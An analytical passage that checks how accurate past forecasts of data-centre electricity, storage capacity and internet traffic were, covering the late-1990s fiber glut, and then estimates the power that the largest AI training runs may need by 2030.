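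Nvidia's agreement with Zayo covers 24 routes, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*. Eight already had enough fiber, ten need more cable and only six are entirely new. Zayo expects to finish the first as early as 2027 and all of them by 2030.

Lumen's finance chief, Chris Stansbury, told Fierce Network that for a new route "the economics stink", and that Lumen had walked away from several such deals. Lumen is still building a route between Seattle and Minneapolis because a partner is sharing the cost. Zayo calls its Nvidia deal good business, but it also has a major customer committed before construction. New long-haul routes are therefore likely to follow large contracts, while most added capacity between existing hubs will probably come from better equipment and more cable in old conduit.

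## How accurate have past electricity forecasts been?

Some forecasts of how much electricity computers will use have been too high and others too low. The best-known early ones were too high, one by about 50% and others several-fold, because they were based on continued rapid growth and too little improvement in efficiency. Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast was too low. It projected almost no growth, just before AI servers began to push consumption up. Forecasts made since 2024 look accurate so far, but most of the growth they predict has yet to happen.

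### The scores

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that "half of the electric grid" could be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the debate it started.

Later forecasts covered data centres in particular. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007), a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), projected electricity use for 2011. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) made global projections to 2030. The earlier edition of Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) made projections to 2020.

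| Forecast | What it covers | Forecast figure | Later figure | Forecast ÷ later figure | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | All US computing, about 2009 | 50% of electricity | About 2% for data centres alone | Several times too high | None yet |
| Brown and colleagues, 2007 | US, 2011 | Over 100 TWh | About 68 TWh | 1.5 | None yet |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015, middle case | World, 2018 | About 480 TWh | 205 TWh | 2.3 | No separate count |
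| Andrae and Edler, 2015, middle case | World, 2030 | 2,967 TWh | About 1,000 TWh (current projection) | 3, provisionally | No separate count |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US, 2020 | 73 TWh | About 100 TWh | 0.7 | Not counted |
| IEA, January 2024 | World, 2026 | 620–1,050 TWh | About 570 TWh without cryptocurrency | Not comparable | Counted |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | US, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh (newer forecast) | Too early | Separate |

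Several of these figures are calculated from published ones. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report puts US consumption at 70 TWh in 2014, up 4% from 2010, which implies about 68 TWh in 2011. The 2020 figure of 96 to 106 TWh is interpolated using growth rates of about 12% a year from 2016 to 2018 and an average of 18% a year over the next five years. The Andrae and Edler figure for 2018 is calculated by assuming that traffic grows at a steady rate.

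The "later figures" are also estimates rather than meter readings, and are subject to revision. Berkeley Lab (2025) now gives 58 TWh for 2014 instead of 70. If the 2011 figure is too high by the same proportion, the EPA study overshot by about 80% instead of 50%.

Cryptocurrency mining can also distort forecasts' accuracy scores. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that don't appear in ordinary server sales, so Berkeley Lab estimates them separately. Its 2024 report cites a US government estimate of about 70 TWh for American mining in 2023, which would add 40% to the lab's 176 TWh estimate for data centres that year.

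The IEA's *Electricity 2024* projected that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency would together use 620–1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure just over 800 TWh. The agency's later series puts data-centre use at only 360 TWh in 2023, so it must exclude most or all cryptocurrency mining. If data-centre use grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh, and mining would have to use at least 230 TWh for the total to reach the central figure. The total will probably be in the lower half of the projected range.

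### Computers and coal

Huber and Mills started from an estimate of current use that was far too high. They calculated that the internet consumed 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that all computing consumed 13%. Koomey (2000), then at Berkeley Lab, found in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* that the internet figure was too high by a factor of about eight. He put all office, telecoms and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity used to manufacture it.

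One error was in the power draw of a personal computer, which Huber and Mills's article assumed to be 1,000 watts with accessories. Staff at Berkeley Lab, the EPA and an industry association replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. The average internet user was online for 12 hours a week, or 624 hours a year. At 150 watts, that would use 94 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with the article's figure of 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Office computers ran for longer, and the critics estimated that one with a monitor and printer drew a constant 60 watts, or about 526 kilowatt-hours a year. They also found that the article had counted twice as many business PCs as there were.

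Growth in national electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year after that, even though internet use was soaring. If the internet had already grown to 8% of electricity demand, total growth should have sped up.

Koomey recalls in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that major newspapers, respected institutions and politicians of both parties repeated the numbers anyway. Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association, and argued that restricting coal would hold back the digital economy. Huber and Mills later gave a more modest forecast of 30–50% in 20 years, according to IEEE Spectrum.

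In a presentation on past forecasting failures, NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, compares Huber and Mills's original claim with the 2% of US electricity that data centres used in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair because Huber and Mills also counted PCs, telecoms networks and chip factories. Even so, that other equipment would have had to use 48% of the country's electricity for the forecast to be correct.

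### How data centres did more with the same electricity

Brown and colleagues made a much more careful forecast. They used a bottom-up model, as Berkeley Lab still does, and their estimate of 61 TWh for 2006 was within 10% of what the lab calculated a decade later. They forecast only five years ahead because shipment forecasts went no further and they doubted that anyone could predict computing technology beyond that.

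The study's forecast of more than 100 TWh for 2011 assumed that efficiency would keep improving at its recent pace. The study also estimated that better management of existing equipment would save 23 TWh that year, lowering consumption to roughly 80 TWh, and that widespread use of the best practices of the time would save 60 TWh, lowering it to roughly 40 TWh. Actual consumption was about 68 TWh, which fell between these two scenarios and was a level the study had expected only with extra effort from operators. The recession that began in late 2007 probably also lowered consumption by reducing server purchases.

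Growth in US data-centre electricity consumption slowed abruptly, from nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005 to 24% over the next five years and 4% from 2010 to 2014. Growth was also slow worldwide. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a study in *Science* that found an increase from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. Over the same period, the number of "compute instances", roughly the separate virtual computers that data centres run, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Electricity use per instance therefore fell by 84%, or about 20% a year.

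Much of the saving came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms and into large cloud sites. An invented example shows why this made such a difference. Suppose a server draws 150 watts when idle and 300 watts at full load. A company has ten of them, each busy 10% of the time:

- Ten servers at 10%: 10 × 165 watts = 1,650 watts
- With a PUE of 2.0: 3,300 watts

A cloud company can do the same work on two servers that are each 50% busy:

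- Two servers at 50%: 2 × 225 watts = 450 watts
- With a PUE of 1.2: 540 watts

The move cuts electricity use by 84%, even with no improvement in the chips. Brown and colleagues estimated that cooling and power equipment used half of all data-centre electricity in 2006, so a PUE of 2.0 was normal at the time. Koomey notes in *Surprise!* that nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale sites, which kept their machines busy. Manufacturers also reduced the power that idle servers drew. Berkeley Lab (2016) estimated that such changes would save about 620 TWh in the United States over the decade to 2020.

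### Multiplying by internet traffic

Andrae and Edler used internet traffic instead of counting machines. They started with about 196 TWh for the world's data centres in 2010, which was accurate. In their middle case, traffic through data centres grows about 76-fold by 2030, while the electricity needed per unit of traffic falls by 10% a year until 2021 and by 5% a year after that:

196 TWh × 76.4 × 0.9¹¹ × 0.95⁹ = about 2,960 TWh

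This matches the total of 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of the world's electricity, reported in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If electricity per unit of traffic had fallen by 20% a year until 2021, as electricity per compute instance did up to 2018, the same formula would give about 810 TWh. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, calls it a common error to project total energy from past energy per unit of data. A network switch's power use depends on the number and speed of its ports, and it uses most of that power even when little data passes through.

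Andrae and Edler's lowest case assumes slower traffic growth and efficiency gains of 15% a year until 2021. It implies that data centres will use about 1,140 TWh in 2030, close to the 1,000 TWh the IEA now expects. But it also implies about 260 TWh in 2018, when they actually used 205 TWh. Consumption stayed below this case for years before AI narrowed the gap. If the case turns out nearly right in 2030, its underestimate of efficiency gains in the 2010s will have offset its omission of the AI boom in the 2020s.

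Andrae has since revised the predictions down and agrees that the old ones were too high, according to DatacenterDynamics, but people still quote them out of context.

### What the 2016 outlook missed

By 2016, it was well established that US data-centre electricity use had levelled off. Berkeley Lab projected that it would rise by just 4% between 2014 and 2020, from 70 to 73 TWh. Consumption was lower in the lab's alternative scenarios, which assumed further efficiency gains.

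AI servers were a negligible share of installed servers until about 2017, so a model based on shipments did not show them. After that, both their number and the total number of servers grew. US data centres used about 76 TWh in 2018, and Berkeley Lab now estimates that consumption from 2018 to 2020 exceeded every scenario in the 2016 report.

On a straight line from 70 to 73 TWh, the forecast implied about 72 TWh in 2018, only 5% below the later estimate. But its starting point was too high, which hid most of its error in growth. The lab has since cut its figure for 2014 from 70 to 58 TWh, so consumption grew by about 31% in four years instead of the expected 3%.

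Some of that inflation arose because the lab, like the earlier forecasts, extended a growth rate too far. It had applied an annual rate to the wattage of the most powerful servers over a very long period, which produced power draws that no manufacturer's servers have reached since. It had also assumed that more servers had already moved from small company sites to large ones, where machines are busier and draw more power.

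### Testing the recent forecasts

Berkeley Lab's three reports overlap in only a few years:

| US data centres | 2016 report | 2024 report | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 70 TWh | 58 TWh | – |
| 2018 | About 72 TWh | 76 TWh | – |
| 2020 | 73 TWh | About 100 TWh | – |
| 2023 | – | 176 TWh | About 168 TWh |
| 2028 | – | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh |

In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which is within the range the 2024 report gave for that year, though at the low end. Their new figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is close to the middle of the earlier range, but this is much weaker evidence that the report was accurate because the new figure is also a forecast, from the same laboratory and largely the same model.

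The new forecast also starts lower and then climbs steeply. Consumption grew by 14% in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect it to grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Reaching 464 TWh would then require growth of about 24% a year. Most of the predicted acceleration comes after the last year for which the lab has complete shipment data.

The 2028 total has stayed near the middle of the range partly because changes in the inputs offset each other. The lab lowered the forecast by halving its assumption for how busy inference servers are, but raised it by increasing expected 2028 server shipments by 20% and starting to count custom AI chips.

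As IDC's recent revisions show, forecasts of accelerator numbers can fall by as much as half while revenue forecasts rise, because the chips are getting larger and dearer. Take two invented forecasts for the same year:

| | Chips | Price each | Revenue | Power each | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast | 10 million | $25,000 | $250 billion | 1 kW | 10 GW |
| Later forecast | 5 million | $60,000 | $300 billion | 2 kW | 10 GW |

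If the number of chips halves and revenue rises by 20%, but the chips need the same total power, the electricity forecast should not change. Scaling it by the chip count would wrongly halve it, and scaling it by revenue would wrongly raise it by 20%. Real revisions are rarely this neat, but an analyst who updates the number of chips without updating the power of each one will introduce a large error.

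The IEA's record so far is good but short. Its April 2025 projection implied that data-centre electricity demand would grow by an average of just under 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. According to the IEA, demand rose by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, which is slightly above the average pace and consistent with the projection. But that year's growth was only 70 of the 530 TWh expected by 2030.

A year or two of data is not enough to distinguish between quite different forecasts. Starting from 485 TWh in 2025, growth of 12% a year gives 543 TWh in 2026 and growth of 17% gives 567 TWh. That difference of about 4% is smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of current use. By 2030 the same two rates give 855 and 1,063 TWh, a difference of 24%.

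### Utilities' long-range forecasts

Electricity companies have overestimated growth in demand for most of the past 50 years. In the early 1970s, US utilities were used to demand rising by about 7% a year, and they ordered power plants accordingly. After the 1973 oil crisis pushed prices up, growth fell to between 2% and 3% a year. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at 7% a year but rises by only 28% at 2.5%, so a ten-year forecast based on the old rate would have been about 54% too high. The industry eventually cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, some of them partly built.

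Utilities kept overestimating demand after the 1970s. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report says they have consistently overestimated both peak and average demand, and cites a 2018 study by Carvallo and colleagues that compared the mid-2000s plans of 12 utilities in the western United States with what happened later. Most had expected too much growth, and a major reason was that they had assumed the economy would grow faster than it did.

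More elaborate forecasting models would not have fixed that problem, because the utilities shared a mistaken assumption. Forecasts for AI have a similar weakness, since utilities, chip analysts and equipment suppliers all rely on the spending plans of a few large technology companies. If those companies cut their budgets, all the forecasts will be too high.

Utilities' forecasts were too high when growth in demand was slowing, but when growth sped up again, their 2022 forecast for 2025 proved too low. Their record therefore does not justify automatically lowering their forecasts.

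### What carries over to AI

Efficiency could again improve more than forecasters expect, but some of the savings of the 2010s are no longer available. Moving work from a building with a PUE of 2.0 to one with a PUE of 1.2 saves 40% of the electricity. AI data centres already average about 1.145, so even perfect cooling and power equipment would save less than 13%. Most AI servers are also in large, professionally run sites from the start, so moving to the cloud won't produce the same savings again.

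Operators could save more electricity by doing the same work on fewer, busier servers. Berkeley Lab assumes that inference servers will run at about 20% of their maximum in 2030, much like the old corporate machines. Under the lab's assumptions, two 10 kW servers at 20% draw 6 kW in total, while one at 40% does the same work with 4 kW. Operators could save that third if they found a way to handle busy periods with fewer machines. While accelerators are scarce, however, operators are more likely to fill the spare time with extra work.

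In the 2010s, efficiency gains nearly offset growth in demand, as the number of compute instances grew by about 26% a year while electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year. With AI, demand has grown faster than efficiency, so AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 even though the energy needed for a given task fell sharply.

Past errors give a rough idea of how wide today's ranges should be. The EPA study's forecast was about 1.5 times the later figure, and the 2016 report's was about 0.7 times. Errors of the same size in Berkeley Lab's central forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 would put actual consumption between about 430 and 930 TWh. This range is wider than the lab's own stress test of 521–843 TWh, and its lower end is almost exactly what the IEA expects for the United States. Two forecasts are far too few for a reliable error margin, but both came from careful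 bottom-up models with about the same time horizon as the current one.

The next few years of data should show which of the two US forecasts is closer. Smith and colleagues' growth rates imply about 302 TWh in 2026, while steady growth from the IEA's 2024 estimate to its 2030 projection would give about 242 TWh that year. Their figures for 2024 differ by only 5%, so a 25% gap in 2026 should be large enough to see.

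## How accurate have past storage and network forecasts been?

IDC's 2019 forecast of the world's storage capacity in 2023 was about 16% too high. Beliefs about internet traffic in the late 1990s were far less accurate. If traffic had kept growing as fast as many investors thought, it would have been about 9,000 times its actual level by the end of 2002. Telecom companies laid tens of millions of miles of fiber partly because of that belief, and many went bankrupt.

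### The storage forecasts

IDC's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (February 2019) forecast 11.7 ZB of installed storage capacity for 2023. The later IDC series that JLL reprinted gives 10.1 ZB for that year, but it dates from July 2023, so that figure is also partly a forecast.

In another forecast, from May 2020, IDC expected average growth of 17.8% a year from 2019 to 2024, which implies 8.1 ZB in 2021 and 11.2 ZB in 2023. An IDC forecast from August 2000 covers the disk capacity shipped each year. It appears in a presentation by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory (Odlyzko, *Internet traffic growth*).

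| Forecast made | What it covers | Forecast | Later figure | Forecast ÷ later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | Disks shipped in 2001 | 7.2 EB | 5.3 EB | 1.4 |
| August 2000 | Disks shipped in 2004 | 56.6 EB | 28.1 EB (newer forecast) | 2.0, provisionally |
| February 2019 | Installed base in 2023 | 11.7 ZB | 10.1 ZB | 1.16 |
| May 2020 | Installed base in 2021 | 8.1 ZB | 7.9 ZB | 1.02 |
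| May 2020 | Installed base in 2023 | 11.2 ZB | 10.1 ZB | 1.11 |

The installed base is easier to forecast than sales because most of next year's capacity is already in service. For the same reason, a small error in the total can hide a large error in growth, which matters to drive makers. The 2020 forecast implied that the installed base would grow by 3.1 ZB between 2021 and 2023, but it grew by only 2.2 ZB. The forecast total was 11% too high, while the growth was about 40% too high.

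Small changes in how companies use their drives can cause large swings in drive sales. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 EB of drives, retires 100 EB a year and normally adds 200 EB for new data, so it buys 300 EB a year. If it finds 100 EB of empty space on its existing drives, it can store the usual amount of new data and buy only 200 EB, a third less. When it goes back to buying 300 EB the next year, its supplier's sales grow by 50%.

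Something similar happened in 2022 and 2023, when cloud companies used up drives they had bought earlier. IDC's May 2023 forecast included the phrase "Decreased Petabyte Demand Near Term" in its title and listed changes in IT spending and fuller use of existing storage among the factors holding back growth. The installed base was growing more slowly than IDC had expected a year earlier.

Disk shipments then almost doubled between 2023 and 2025 but still fell short of demand. Extrapolation would have produced a forecast that was too high for 2023 if based on the 2021 boom, and too low for 2025 if based on the slump.

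### Why 175 zettabytes of data didn't mean 175 zettabytes of drives

In its best-known forecast, IDC predicted that the world would create 175 ZB of data in 2025. For that total, IDC counted a film again each time someone streamed it.

If people and companies kept 1–2% of the 175 ZB, the share IDC gave in 2019, they would need 1.75 to 3.5 ZB of storage. Factories made about 2.6 ZB of disk and flash in 2025, which is within this range. But the range is too wide to be useful to a manufacturer, because the need for storage would double if the share kept rose from 1% to 2%, even if the amount of data created stayed the same.

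IDC's 175 ZB figure is also hard to check. Manufacturers can count the drives they ship, but nobody can measure the data from every phone, camera and sensor in the world, so IDC has to model the total.

### Did internet traffic double every 100 days?

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is equivalent to growing 12.6-fold in a year. It credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying traffic between cities.

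The claim had once been nearly true. Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimates that traffic on the main US networks rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later. That is a doubling about every 112 days. After that, traffic roughly doubled each year:

| December | Estimated US traffic, TB a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
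|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 5–8 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 62–99 million |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 780–1,250 million |

The figures for later years are estimates because the US government stopped funding the main network at the end of 1994, and the private companies that took over rarely published their traffic. Some networks did publish data, including SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic on the link between SWITCH and the United States grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in late 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend. This was evidence against the popular idea that new capacity would quickly create its own demand.

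A simple calculation could also have exposed the error. Some people said traffic was doubling every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year and almost 17 million-fold over six years. Odlyzko calculated that, even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have had to use about 1.5 megabits per second day and night by the end of 2000. Most people then had modems that could send at most 28 kilobits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

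UUNET's figures may have added to the confusion. Its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, claimed tenfold annual growth in May 2000, but the accompanying slides showed sevenfold growth in network capacity multiplied by distance. That measure can grow much faster than traffic when a company is building long new links.

In 2010 Andrew Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, summarised the engineers' recollections. Veterans at large providers were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they kept quiet, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the claim helped them get money for equipment. Managers at AT&T's internet service had been telling customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting in late 2000, Odlyzko persuaded them that it was only doubling. Many people there seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing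 about fourfold a year and its market share was therefore rising fast.

Forecasters also expected internet traffic to keep doubling every year for longer than it did. *Traffic Jam Could Lift Telecom* (Haley, 2003) reported an IDC forecast that traffic would grow 29-fold between 2002 and the end of 2007, or almost double every year. Ciena now gives 20–30% a year as the historical norm for network traffic, and at 25% traffic takes about three years to double.

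### How the fiber surplus arose

Investors made a second mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of US long-distance capacity. Telephone calls used 45% and grew by 10% a year, and companies' private data networks used the other 45% and grew by 40% a year. At those rates, total demand over the next four years would grow by:

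0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 4.0 times

This matches Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the number of US long-distance fiber miles about fivefold. That alone would have only slightly exceeded the growth in demand, but new equipment could also send many more colours of light down each strand, which multiplied its potential capacity by about 100. Together, these changes made it possible to increase total capacity about 500-fold.

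Even that would have been too little if internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, because the same calculation would give about 2,500-fold growth in demand. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which built long-distance networks, told financial analysts that the supply of US fiber couldn't possibly meet demand within a few years. By 2002, one strand of fiber with the best equipment could carry 800 gigabits per second, while all the traffic on the main US internet networks averaged about 300.

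NYU Stern estimates the cost of laying 90 million miles of fiber at about $30 billion. RVA forecasts that US companies will add more than twice that many miles between 2025 and 2029.

### How much of the fiber went unused?

Most of the fiber capacity was unused, but the published percentages measure different things. A company can leave a strand "dark", with no equipment sending light through it. On a lit strand, it may use only some of the available colours of light, and each may carry less data than it could.

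- Channel Futures (2001) reported a study by the consultancy TeleChoice of 22 US routes. An average route had 690 strands, of which about 150, or 22%, were lit.
- Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that carriers used only 10% of the available colours on lit strands.
- The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated in March 2001 that US networks were using an average of 3% of their capacity, and later gave 10.7% for 2002, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*.

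If the first two figures applied to the same routes, companies had switched on only about 2% of the capacity their fiber could have provided.

Some unused fiber is normal. Digging up a street is expensive, so companies lay more strands than they need at first. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports that Qwest, another network builder, said lighting fiber cost one to two times as much as laying it. A company could therefore put off much of the cost by leaving strands unlit until customers arrived.

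TeleChoice used this kind of reasoning to deny that there was a surplus of fiber, and warned of a shortage soon. It was wrong. Converge Digest reported that Corning estimated North American demand for fiber fell by about 65% in 2002. Corning had already idled factories and laid off 12,000 workers, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). Companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade after the crash, according to Communications of the ACM.

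Part of the problem was that homes and small offices couldn't make full use of the long-distance networks. Michael Powell, then head of the Federal Communications Commission, told a Senate hearing that only about 14 million of the 65 million US households paying for internet access had broadband in July 2002. The shortage of fast local connections left long-distance fiber idle, much as a shortage of grid power could leave fiber to a new AI campus idle.

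### A correct forecast didn't save Global Crossing

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006) includes Powell's testimony that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 US jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in the two years before he testified. Since November 2001, 23 wired or fixed wireless providers had gone bankrupt. Communications of the ACM reports more than 60 telecom bankruptcies by 2002. Bad traffic forecasts weren't the only cause. WorldCom, for example, went bankrupt after disclosing accounting fraud.

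Global Crossing, which built undersea and land networks, based its business plan on traffic doubling each year, which was about right. Its mistake was to assume that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Several built competing cables, and prices fell. Odlyzko, who advised on lawsuits after the telecom crash, gave this account in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 email discussion started by Täht.

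Global Crossing's traffic forecast was sound, but it misjudged prices and competition. Its chief executive, John Legere, told the Senate Commerce Committee that independent studies had predicted any surplus of transatlantic capacity would disappear by 2003. Instead, customers saw that capacity was plentiful and delayed purchases to get a better price. Many internet start-ups that had been buying capacity could no longer raise money. Global Crossing, which had borrowed more than $8 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

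### How similar is the AI boom?

Suppliers are again the main source of network forecasts, and outsiders still can't see most of the traffic inside cloud companies' networks. This time, however, the shortage shows up in prices, which are stronger evidence than an unmeasured growth rate. But high prices now don't guarantee demand for fiber that companies plan to finish in 2029.

Better optics are less likely to cause another surprise on the same scale. In the late 1990s, they multiplied the potential capacity of a fiber strand by 100 in four years, but recent upgrades have raised the speed of each long-haul channel only four- to sixfold.

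Today's buyers are also financially stronger than the builders of the 1990s, many of whom borrowed heavily and laid fiber before they had customers for it. Lumen and Zayo now have large contracts for much of their new capacity, and some of Corning's customers pay in advance. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay for fiber out of profits from other businesses. A company that sells only AI services has no such profits, so its contracts are less secure if its revenue falls short of forecasts. Even large companies can honour their existing contracts but stop signing new ones, which would leave suppliers with too many factories.

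A surplus of fiber would probably keep some of its value for decades. Lumen recently used conduit that had been empty for 25 years. The glass may lose value faster than the conduit. Odlyzko's impression, in the discussion Täht started, is that companies never lit much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber became available. In some cases, they pulled the newer fiber through spare conduits from the boom.

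Accelerators lose their value much sooner. Berkeley Lab assumes they last five years on average, so if demand arrived five years late, most of the chips would be due for replacement before anyone needed them. But a surplus of short-lived equipment also clears faster. Disk shipments almost doubled within two years of the 2023 slump, while the fiber surplus held back new construction for most of a decade.

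## How much of the power will frontier AI need?

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, projects that the largest AI training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The lower end is plausible, given the campuses that companies are building now. A run at the upper end would need a data centre costing $640–800 billion at the IEA's price per gigawatt, about as much as the large cloud companies together plan to invest in 2026.

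### One run, one campus, one developer

A training run usually draws power for only a few months. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok 3 model on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators at its Colossus site in Memphis. The site had a peak capacity of about 150 MW, and the run may have taken around 120 days. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released two years earlier, needed about 22 MW.

A campus can have much more or much less power than a single training run uses. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, serves its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as well as Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so its capacity is a poor guide to the power needed for any one company's largest model. A developer can also link several campuses by fiber for a single run.

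A developer's total power use includes training, research experiments and serving users. Anthropic uses Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW), and the Lake Mariner campus (210 MW). In May 2026 it also contracted for all of the original Colossus site, now 340 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). These three sites total about 1.6 GW, not counting Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 or Amazon's other sites. These figures cover only IT power, so cooling and other overhead would add 20–50%.

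The total power a developer needs depends heavily on how it divides its computers between training, research and serving users. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training in 2024, $2 billion on serving users and $1 billion on research. In a 2022 paper, Facebook put training at 20% of its AI power capacity. If a 4 GW training run used all of a developer's training capacity, the developer would need 8 GW in total with OpenAI's split and 20 GW with Facebook's. Both splits are old, and neither company has said how it will divide its computers in 2030.

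A training run that draws 4 GW for 200 days would use about 19 TWh, only 2% of what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Supplying 4 GW to one developer at one time is harder than supplying the total energy.

### From 150 MW to several gigawatts

The computing used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly, because chips do more work per watt and developers let runs last longer. EPRI and Epoch AI combine the three trends in one formula:

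growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With past rates of roughly 4, 1.4 and 1.26, the formula gives power growth of 2.27-fold a year, fairly close to the observed 2.1- to 2.2-fold.

The white paper assumes that compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.2 a year through 2030, while efficiency improves by 33–52% a year. The higher figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the work a chip does for the same power. The paper also assumes that training runs lengthen by only 10–20% a year, since many already last more than 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first.

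Varying all three rates at random gives power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

Grok 3 can serve as a worked example. Its 150 MW in early 2025 leaves five years of growth, and the middle of the assumed ranges is 42% for efficiency and 15% for run length:

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.57 times a year

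150 MW × 2.57⁵ = about 17 GW

This is slightly above the published range because Grok 3 used more than the 100 MW starting point. Slower growth in compute changes the result enormously:

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in power per year | Largest run in early 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times | 2.57 times | 17 GW |
| 3 times | 1.84 times | 3.1 GW |
| 2 times | 1.22 times | 0.4 GW |

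The other two assumptions matter less. The 2030 figure changes by a factor of about two between the low and high ends of the assumed range for efficiency gains. It also changes by about that much if training runs lengthen by 26% a year, as in the past, instead of 10%.

The three rates also affect each other. If developers can't make runs longer, they may accept less training compute instead of building a bigger cluster. More efficient chips might lead them to train larger models with the same power. EPRI acknowledges this problem and offers a simpler projection, which assumes power keeps growing at its past rate of 2.2 times a year and gives a result near the bottom of the range.

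### Will training compute keep growing fourfold?

Cost is the best reason to expect a slowdown. At the IEA's price, even a 4 GW data centre would cost $160–200 billion. One company might pay that for a site that also serves customers for years, but AI spending is already straining budgets. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

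More efficient training methods are a weaker reason to expect lower power demand. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computing that Meta used for a similarly capable one, and needed only around 3 MW. But EPRI cites an estimate that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold every year for a decade, and developers still kept increasing the total computing they used. After DeepSeek's next model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, every large US cloud company announced higher AI spending.

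Reasoning models could shift computing from training to use, since they give better answers when they work longer on each question. But they also need their own training, which improves with scale. The white paper concludes that fourfold annual growth will probably continue in the near term but must eventually slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. A slowdown in 2028 or 2029 would be consistent with that conclusion, and growth of 3 times a year instead of 4.2 would put the Grok example below the bottom of the published range.

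Power supply could also slow growth. Epoch AI says it did not model supply limits in detail and isn't certain that so much growth is feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end.

### The campuses that exist

Satellite images provide a check on these forecasts that developers' announcements can't. The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, and would reach about 50 GW if developers completed them all. Epoch AI separately tracks 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. The sites' average draw is typically 60–80% of their capacity.

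Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from the cooling equipment visible on and around its buildings. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it uses the power their servers draw instead. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A 20% difference between two estimates is therefore weak evidence that one site has more IT power than the other.

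The ranking changes quickly as well. Colossus 2 led in September at 946 MW. New Carlisle overtook it on 19 October, and by 23 November Colossus 2 was ahead again:

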